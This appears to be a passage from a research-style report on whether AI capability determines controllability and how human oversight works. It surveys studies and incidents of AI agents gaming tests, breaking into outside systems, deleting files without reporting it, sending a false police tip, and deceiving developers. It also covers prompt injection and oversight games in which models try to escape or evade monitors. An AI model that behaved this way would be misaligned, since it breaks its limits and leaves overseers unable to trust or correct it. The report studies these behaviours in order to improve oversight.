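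All the failures were simulated too, and some of the simulations pushed the models towards misbehaving. In one scenario, the agent's instructions told it to secretly keep part of a malware sample that it was supposed to destroy. An agent that did so was obeying whoever wrote its instructions and deceiving other people. This is a serious safety problem, but such an agent may be very easy to direct.

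An experiment by Huang and colleagues on a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, provides better evidence about the role of capability. They trained the model further on examples chosen to counter its worst motives. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average score on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. The failure rate fell to 22% when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was prone to. A single capability scale would put the original and retrained models at almost the same point, so capability does not determine how often a model fails these tests.

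### Do the strongest models cheat less?

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, has tested more recent models for cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage but deleted a large file another team was still using and never reported it.

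| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In this test, the most capable models behaved better than most of the others. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for overall capability in November 2026, and both are near the top of Gray Swan's table. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are generally less capable than the leading closed models, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

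Control failures in current models only roughly follow capability. Fable ranks above Astra for capability but cheated about five times as often. Sol, which OpenAI sells as a cheaper model than Astra, cheated almost as rarely as Astra did. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A model's developer seems to be a better guide to how often it cheats than its capability is, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies also make the most capable models, so the link between capability and good behaviour may last only until a careless competitor catches up. Developers can also change their models' cheating rates quickly. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated far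 less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The order of the developers changes when Gray Swan tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, ranks two Gemini 4 models first because attackers succeeded against them only about 2% of the time. Claude models came next. Attackers took over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anyone combining these failures into a single number for controllability, like the *k* used earlier, would have to decide how much each one matters. Capability could also predict one of them well and another badly.

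### Hard tasks, training and instructions

Stronger models may cheat less simply because they can solve more tasks honestly. If so, they might cheat more when the tasks get harder. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the program that measures success. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman takes this to suggest that developers' training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution.

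If that is right, Gray Swan's results depend partly on how difficult its 25 scenarios are for each model. Astra's low rate would then predict its behavior on tasks it can complete honestly. But people tend to give better models harder work, and the cheating could return when tasks approach the limit of what those models can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an extreme case in a cybersecurity test that was impossible to complete because of a set-up mistake. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

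AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers many ordinary runs as well. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system while following set rules. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not part of the exercise. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI concluded that it depends heavily on how developers train their models.

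One comparison in Thaman's study supports this explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 are closely related, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that a program marks as successful. Thaman links this training to more cheating. The training also improves reasoning, so cheating and some abilities may increase together because they share a cause. A developer that used the same method but caught and penalised cheating might get the abilities without it.

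Instructions make a large difference too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. All but one cheated under the ordinary instructions. Listing the forbidden methods and threatening automatic failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated successfully under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when the wording was stricter. Adding a sentence to the instructions may therefore change an agent's behaviour more than switching to a somewhat more capable model, though not always for the better.

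Better training does not guarantee that each model improves on the last. Anthropic's models improved on Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse than earlier OpenAI models on a test by AISI. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra also created false identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them, so ordinary users would have seen less of this behaviour.

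### What a small group of similar models can show

So far, there is little evidence that control failures consistently rise or fall with capability. Gray Swan's most capable models cheated less than most, AISI saw no clear trend, and reasoning raised the Qwen models' motive scores. A customer choosing between two leading agents would learn more from tests of their behaviour than from their capability rankings.

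But samples this small could easily hide a real trend. With 13 unrelated models and no true relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.55, positive or negative, about once in twenty tries. Weaker correlations are therefore hard to tell from chance. Huang and colleagues' sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because five of the 13 models belong to the Qwen family and probably share much of their training.

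Most of the models are also fairly close together in capability. Training might therefore explain most of the differences in control failures among today's leading models, even if a much larger increase in capability would have a greater effect than training. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, though it strongly affects who becomes a professional.

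Testers can also count only the cheating they notice, so AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and testers catch nine cases in ten, for a measured rate of 9%. A stronger model cheats in 20% of runs but hides it better, and testers catch only a third of the cases. Its measured rate is below 7%, so it looks safer although it cheats twice as often. Asking the models would not solve this, since AISI found that they did not reliably admit to cheating. AISI also warns that its detection methods may work less well on more capable models, and that each successful attempt could do more damage even if the rate stays the same.

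The studies provide even less evidence about whether capability sets an upper limit on control. That claim concerns systems that could defeat every practical attempt to stop them. As far as anyone knows, the testers could have switched off every model in these studies at any time, so however well or badly the models behaved, the results would not have shown whether people can control a superintelligence.

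## What does effective oversight depend on besides the system's capability?

Testers who can switch off a model at any time still have to notice when they should. Whether they notice depends partly on the model, since some hide their misbehaviour better than others, but also on how people organise the oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it, and judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

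One of their examples is software that highlights possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. A radiologist makes the diagnosis and corrects the software's mistakes. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy, and a compliance officer can insist that the developer retrain it. The radiologist may notice that the software has missed one patient's bleed, but only someone with figures for hundreds of patients can tell that it misses more bleeds than it did last year.

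### What an overseer needs

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor a system only if they have the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would deal with the problem without unacceptable downsides. A radiologist on a night shift might recognise that the software is failing but have no authority to suspend it.

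Oversight can fail because of one unmet condition, even if the others are met. Suppose hospital staff oversee an AI system, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success: the information they need arrives, they notice it, they interpret it correctly, they decide to act, and they act successfully. If the steps are independent, oversight works 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. If the hospital's software logs so little that the information arrives only 10% of the time, the total falls to about 7%. Better staff training could then raise it to 10% at most.

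Effective oversight also depends on people's willingness to do it, which is easy to overlook. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. Even without such targets, overseers may lose interest. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course gave 159 students an AI learning assistant, and the tutors had to comment on its behaviour in at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once, so most of them had no effect.

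Faas and colleagues tried changing the tutors' software. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and the tutors liked a feature for sharing examples with each other, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. Eight tutors are too few to represent overseers in general, and the stakes were low. Still, the tutors' problem was that they could not see what effect their comments had, and changing the assistant's capability would not have solved it.

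### Before, during and after

Overseers can step in at different times. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, and schedules or declines meetings, and it handles dozens of items an hour.

Someone overseeing an agent that answers messages could approve each action before the agent takes it. This gives her a say in every reply, but takes so much time that she might as well answer the messages herself. She could instead watch the agent work and interrupt when needed. That is faster, but she has to be there, and people are bad at paying attention for long periods when nothing seems to be going wrong.

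A third possibility is to read the agent's records at the end of the week, which can reveal patterns that no single action would. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But over the week it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Their supervisor would never have wanted that, though she might have approved every refusal if the agent had asked her one at a time. Later review also comes too late to prevent some mistakes, such as the agent sending a confidential manuscript to half a dozen people.

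Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that she also set limits in advance, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision back to her. She might forbid it from sending unpublished work and require it to ask her before turning down a student. At the end of the week she inspects the results and revises the instructions. She still intervenes live, but only in the situations she has specified.

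Her instructions have little effect unless something makes the agent follow them. Software can block attachments even if the agent tries to send them, but an instruction to be generous with students depends on whether the agent understands it and tends to comply. A more capable model may better understand what she meant, but it may also find more ways around a badly worded rule.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides the oversight of advanced models into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. An organisation can combine all three, and a later stage may catch a fault that an earlier one missed.

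### Approval that changes nothing

Requiring a person to approve every action may provide no oversight, even though it looks like the strictest form. Faas and colleagues, following a classification by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, distinguish a person *in* the loop, without whom the process produces no result, from a person *on* the loop, who can correct a process that would otherwise run without them. Oversight is the ability to correct. Someone who approves everything out of habit is only a step in the process, slightly delaying the agent's actions without changing them, and "supplies no oversight at all", as Faas and colleagues put it.

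A high approval rate does not prove that an approver has stopped checking carefully. If 99% of an agent's proposals are fine, a careful approver will accept about 99% of them and a careless one will accept them all. An employer could tell the two apart by planting a few bad proposals, much as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

Even an approver who reads every proposal may contribute little if all her information comes from the agent. If a research leader sees only the agent's note "declined, low priority" about a message, she has only the agent's own judgment to check the decision against. To assess it independently, she would need to see the original message or know something about the sender that the agent did not.

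Routine approval can also be worse than having no approver, because colleagues may drop other precautions if they think someone is checking. The approver then takes the blame for decisions she had no real chance to influence. A legal duty of human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, does not by itself prevent this. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the Act's approach ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people.

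### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose a reviewer can check 400 actions a day and spots 90% of the bad ones she checks. If an agent takes 200 actions a day, she can check them all and catch 90% of the bad ones. If the same agent takes 10,000 a day, she can check only 4% of them. If she chooses which to check at random, she catches 3.6% of the bad ones (0.04 × 0.9).

If 1% of the agent's actions are bad, the person overseeing it misses one bad action every five days on average in the first case and about 96 every day in the second. The model is the same in both cases, so its place on a capability scale does not determine how well people oversee it.

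The agent's owner has several ways to improve the second result. Twenty-five reviewers could check all 10,000 actions and catch 90% of the bad ones again. A cheaper option is a program that picks the 400 most suspicious actions for the one reviewer. If those include 80% of the bad ones, she catches 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all the bad actions. The owner could also forbid the riskiest kinds of action, which would leave fewer bad actions to catch.

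A more capable agent may finish a job in fewer steps, which would make the reviewer's work easier, but its owner may then give it more jobs. Capability matters more for the program that flags suspicious actions, which is often another AI model. Whether that program finds 80% or 8% of the bad actions may depend on how its abilities compare with the agent's.

### The capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this comparison with games between language models. One player, the "Houdini", tries to get away with something, and the other, the "Guard", tries to stop it. Each model received a rating in each role, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If *H* is the Houdini's rating and *G* is the Guard's,

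probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below the Houdini wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues then examined how skill in each role depends on general capability, which they measured by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. They proposed a curve that is flat, then rises in a straight line, then becomes flat again. Below a certain level of general capability, a model cannot play the game at all. Above that level, its skill rises steadily until it plays so well that more general capability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

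They tested the curve on a game in which players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win on their next turn, and the same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers. The models' results roughly followed the proposed curve, levelling off once models had found this strategy.

If an extra point of general capability improves both roles equally, the Guard's chances on the rising part of the curve depend only on the gap between the two models. A Guard with a general rating of 1,000 then has the same chance against a Houdini rated 1,200 as a Guard rated 1,300 against a Houdini rated 1,500. The second Houdini is much more capable than the first but no harder for its Guard to oversee. Predicting how oversight will go therefore requires knowing the overseer's capability as well as the system's.

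They must also know the task, because general capability did not help the two roles equally in the four games meant to resemble real oversight:

| Game | What the players do | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One player hides among five villagers, who try to identify and expel it | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them | The judge improves, the debaters do not |
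| Backdoor Code | One model hides a flaw in a program, and another inspects the program | Both sides improve, the one hiding the flaw faster |
| Wargames | One model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and another plays its monitor | The monitor improves, the escaping AI hardly does |

In three of the four games, extra capability helped the overseer more than the model it was overseeing. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked; they were no better at hiding the flaws. The Wargames result is harder to trust because the Houdini only described its escape, and a third model decided whether it had succeeded.

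The rules of a game can also favour one side when both players are equally capable. Guards had this advantage in Backdoor Code, where even the best Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight to give the overseer such an advantage from the start. If each point of general capability adds one point of skill, a 400-point advantage from the rules cancels a 400-point capability gap. In real oversight, the advantage might come from better records, the power to pause the system, or having few enough actions to check.

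AGI and superintelligence are defined by comparison with people, so a system's rank on a single capability scale roughly indicates how far it is ahead of a person working without help. If people's abilities stay the same while AI improves, rank should predict, on average, how hard it is for such a person to oversee a system. Rank is a poorer guide when the overseer has AI assistants nearly as capable as the system. Whether the system's capability sets an upper limit on oversight then depends largely on whether people can trust those assistants.

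### Chains of overseers

Some AI companies hope to establish trust in AI overseers step by step. People would check a fairly weak model, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue until they had a trusted model strong enough to oversee a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the probability that the whole process works is the product of the probabilities of success at each step.

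Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, the rules give every overseer a 400-point advantage, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill in both roles. The formula then gives these results:

| Number of steps | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

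Oversight with four steps is nearly four times as likely to succeed as oversight with one, but eight steps work less well than four. Engels and colleagues found that a single step generally works best when the rules favour the system being overseen, so adding steps cannot make up for badly designed oversight.

When they applied this calculation to the four games, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, oversight succeeded 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap grew. Repeating the process also adds risk. Even if each attempt had a 90% chance of success, at least one failure in seven attempts would be more likely than not.

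These figures are not forecasts for real AI systems, because the researchers instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, the games were simple, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. Models from the same company might share a blind spot, so a problem missed once would pass every later check. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a long chain can make up for a large capability gap.

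The games also leave out the possibility that capable systems give their overseers less information. Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make leading models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had expected. If these trends continue, greater capability will hurt oversight both by widening the gap and by reducing the information that overseers receive.

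### Break-ins and a false police tip

Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 illustrate how capability and oversight combine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the test set-up had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products, which is normal in such tests.

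Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed some records, and the company didn't find a fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. A person reading 400 of these a day would have needed 63 years. The review found no other case as serious, but its reliability depends on how well one Claude model can recognise another's misbehaviour.

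Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites three causes: a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Capability also mattered, because a model without hacking skills could not have broken in even with an internet connection.

In a separate test, the UK institute deliberately provided an internet connection. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design before resuming most of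 them. These changes improve oversight without making the models less capable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, among several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

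Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Nobody stopped the model at the time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find the tip in its own records until 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. The police never investigated the tip, because it had gone to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

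Anthropic considers the false tip and the other actions in that report much less serious than the break-ins. Capability is probably part of the reason, since filling in a form takes far less skill than breaking into a computer system. But the model's modest abilities did not make its mistake quicker to find. A person who had to read and approve each submission could have stopped it in seconds.

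## How do institutions change what AI systems do and who controls them?

A small institutional arrangement, such as a rule that a person must approve every form an agent submits, changes what the agent does without changing its capabilities. Larger arrangements determine which agents work together, what they tell each other, whose work counts as finished and who gives the orders. Some of these also affect capability, because a group of agents may be able to do things that none of its members could do alone.

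### Capability that belongs to a group

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence left out organisations, but his 2014 book included collective superintelligence as one of its forms. This is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across very general domains far exceeds that of anything in existence today. Bostrom expected such a group to do best on problems that can easily be divided into parts. A large organisation can build a space shuttle, for example, which no engineer could do alone.

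Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the same idea to AGI, which they define as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI, and they call such a network a patchwork AGI. In a small example, a group of agents analyses a company's finances and writes a report, which no member could do alone. One agent hands out the work and combines the results, another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends.

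Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressures to favour groups of AI agents. The most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Agents also coordinate more easily than employees. They exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of one model, and a single coordinator can deal with every member directly.

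Where such a group sits on the single scale depends on whether a tester rates the whole group or each member. The network might count as AGI while each member remains narrow, much as ExxonMobil's reviewers gave a group of data-repair agents a higher capability rating than any agent in it. How the agents are organized also matters. Tomašev and colleagues warn that better software for distributing tasks could suddenly turn a network into an AGI. Each agent's capabilities would stay the same, so a regulator who tested the agents one by one would miss the change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

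Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by looking for groups that routinely solve tasks beyond any single member, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when one arrives. Groups that include people are harder to classify, because a large company with computers can already do everything that people do. They would still count a mixed group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people only for narrow jobs and set the objectives itself. This classification depends on who is in charge rather than on capability.

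Stopping a group of AI agents is harder than stopping one, because somebody has to find every subtask that its members have passed on to others. But Tomašev and colleagues think a group may be easier to govern, because messages and payments between agents pass through channels that an operator can record, slow down or block, while the reasoning inside a single model is hard to see. They propose keeping agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, with automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when activity looks dangerous. Their argument is weaker for agents that meet on the open internet, where nobody controls all the channels.

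### Better models or better arrangements

If a group of agents performs badly, its owner can buy better models or reorganise the existing ones. Han (2026) compared these options in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*. In Han's experiments, an institution is a set of rules about who sees and reports what, which reports count, how the group updates its shared record and how that record reaches whoever makes the decision.

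One experiment used a puzzle with twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards. A card might rule out answers K and E. Several worker models each copied a few cards into a shared table, a program checked each entry against the original card, and a final model chose the answer. All the models were small versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

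| Arrangement | Decisive clues in the shared table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three workers with four cards each | 76% | 96% |
| Four workers with four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

The small models, in their best arrangement, beat a Llama model almost nine times their size by 58 percentage points. The larger model made the same number of attempts but had no procedure for bringing all the clues together, so its ability did little to make up for the clues it never received.

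Han also tested what happens when several reports repeat the same mistake. Voting and debate preserved the error because the reports agreed. Small models that checked every report against the original record beat the larger model by 68 points.

A third experiment simulated a group in which some reporters could profit by lying. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, while giving reporters better information without an audit raised it only to 40%. When auditors had no way to recognise a lie, even the heaviest penalty made no difference. The liars were simple simulated agents. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models the same opportunity to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the audit result is a prediction about dishonest agents that nobody has yet tested on language models.

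Han concludes that an institution helps more than a better model when three conditions hold. The problem must come from how the group handles information, so that a stronger model would have it too. The institution's rules must respond to something real that it can check. Finally, whoever makes the decision must be able to use the result. This last condition can fail. In a question-answering test, a model did worse when given the same evidence as a structured summary instead of ordinary passages.

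Greater capability can make an institution redundant. Han gave three stronger models the raw information from other tasks and asked them to process it themselves. The institution's rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 greatly and Gemini 2.5 Pro less, but they didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it could already do the same processing alone. A company that upgrades its models may therefore find that some of its procedures no longer improve the answers. Han measured whether groups reached the right answer, but a procedure that doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth keeping for oversight. A shared record, for example, can let a person see what the agents did.

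### Simulated governments

An agent may be able to follow the rules and still tend to break them. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) studied this in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* by having AI agents play government bodies such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. They wrote three constitutions. The one they labelled "communist" concentrated authority in a small executive and a central planning agency. The "socialist" one had an elected legislature, a planning commission and labour councils, and the "federal" one separated the president, Congress and the courts. The constitutions are stylised templates, so the results are not evidence about real countries.

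A separate AI model checked the transcripts for bribery, cover-ups, favouritism and similar abuses. A run counted as a failure if any passage showed a serious enough abuse.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
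| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails under every structure. This is true of Claude and GPT-5 mini. Their failure rates differ by 21 percentage points when averaged over the three constitutions, while the "socialist" and "federal" constitutions differ by 58 points when averaged over the two models. Across all six models, however, average failure rates vary more by model (43% to 100%) than by constitution (68% to 89%). Someone choosing among all the models and constitutions would therefore do better to pick the model first and then the constitution.

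Vedanta and Kumaraguru make an exception in their conclusion for Qwen3.5 4B, which committed severe corruption in every run. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure, but their own results make this hard to believe. The larger 9B model from the same family committed severe corruption in only half of its runs under the "socialist" constitution. Claude and GPT-5 mini, almost certainly the most capable models in the study, failed least often. A simpler explanation is that some small models are bad at following rules, regardless of who oversees them.

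Each percentage also comes from only eight to twelve runs. When a model fails in four runs out of ten, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The "federal" government had 28 agents and the "socialist" one had 23, so part of the difference between them may come from the federal one having more agents that could misbehave.

### How cheating spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) has much larger samples. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each of which was one session of a model that submits work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing a program that recognised the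 test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' latest programs. An automatic check marked a program as accepted if it passed every test, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

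The teams' instructions explained that the check would accept any program that passed the tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to follow. When Vaid showed that explanation to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did when told in an extra line that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the file, where agents could still see a method that worked. Of the agents who saw them, 34% went on to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

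Warnings from honest teammates worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file showed a cheat without marking it as accepted, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted the cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later without warnings, and to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Cheating did not spread on a different problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

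The same model, at the same point on any capability scale, cheated 4% or 94% of the time depending on what a file contained. Capability therefore does not determine how often an agent breaks its instructions, and testing the agent alone can be badly misleading. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. However, Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The task also made cheating unusually tempting, because honest work could never pass. Agents may be less likely to copy a cheat when they can succeed honestly.

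### Approvals and the speed of a superintelligence

Institutions can also slow an agent down. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* uses a simulation to estimate how much this would matter for a superintelligence. Luuk uses "control" to mean an AI's action surface, so restricting control means allowing the AI fewer actions.

Luuk summarises an agent's effect on the world as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, each between 0 and 1. If *I* is 0.9, *K* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.5, the total is 1.26. Removing all the agent's intelligence would reduce the total to 0.9, while halving its control would reduce it to 0.63. Every term contains *C*, so the formula assumes that restricting an agent's actions is more effective than limiting its intelligence. Luuk presents it as a way to distinguish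 routes to harm and does not claim to have measured them.

In the simulation, an agent tests ideas one at a time, such as possible flaws in a piece of software. Useful ideas improve its position and open up new ones, but most ideas lead nowhere. The agent's intelligence is the probability *β* that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share *r* of the ideas is useful, then

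chance of picking a useful idea = *β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

Luuk gives the superintelligent agent a *β* of 0.9 and the ordinary one a *β* of 0.1. If 5% of ideas are useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 90.5% of the time and the ordinary agent 14.5% of the time, so the superintelligent agent advances about six times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but cannot exceed a factor of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

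Testing an idea takes one unit of time in the digital version. Luuk then required authorisation for ten of the most important ideas, which raised the time to test each one to 20 units.

| | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisations | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Ten required authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisations burden intelligent agents more, because these agents waste so little time that waiting makes up most of their total. Much of this effect is arithmetic, because adding similar delays to a short time and a long one always brings their ratio closer to 1. In absolute terms, authorisations added more time to the ordinary agent's total (56 units) than to the superintelligent agent's (41). The superintelligent agent still finished sooner with authorisations than the ordinary agent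 did without them.

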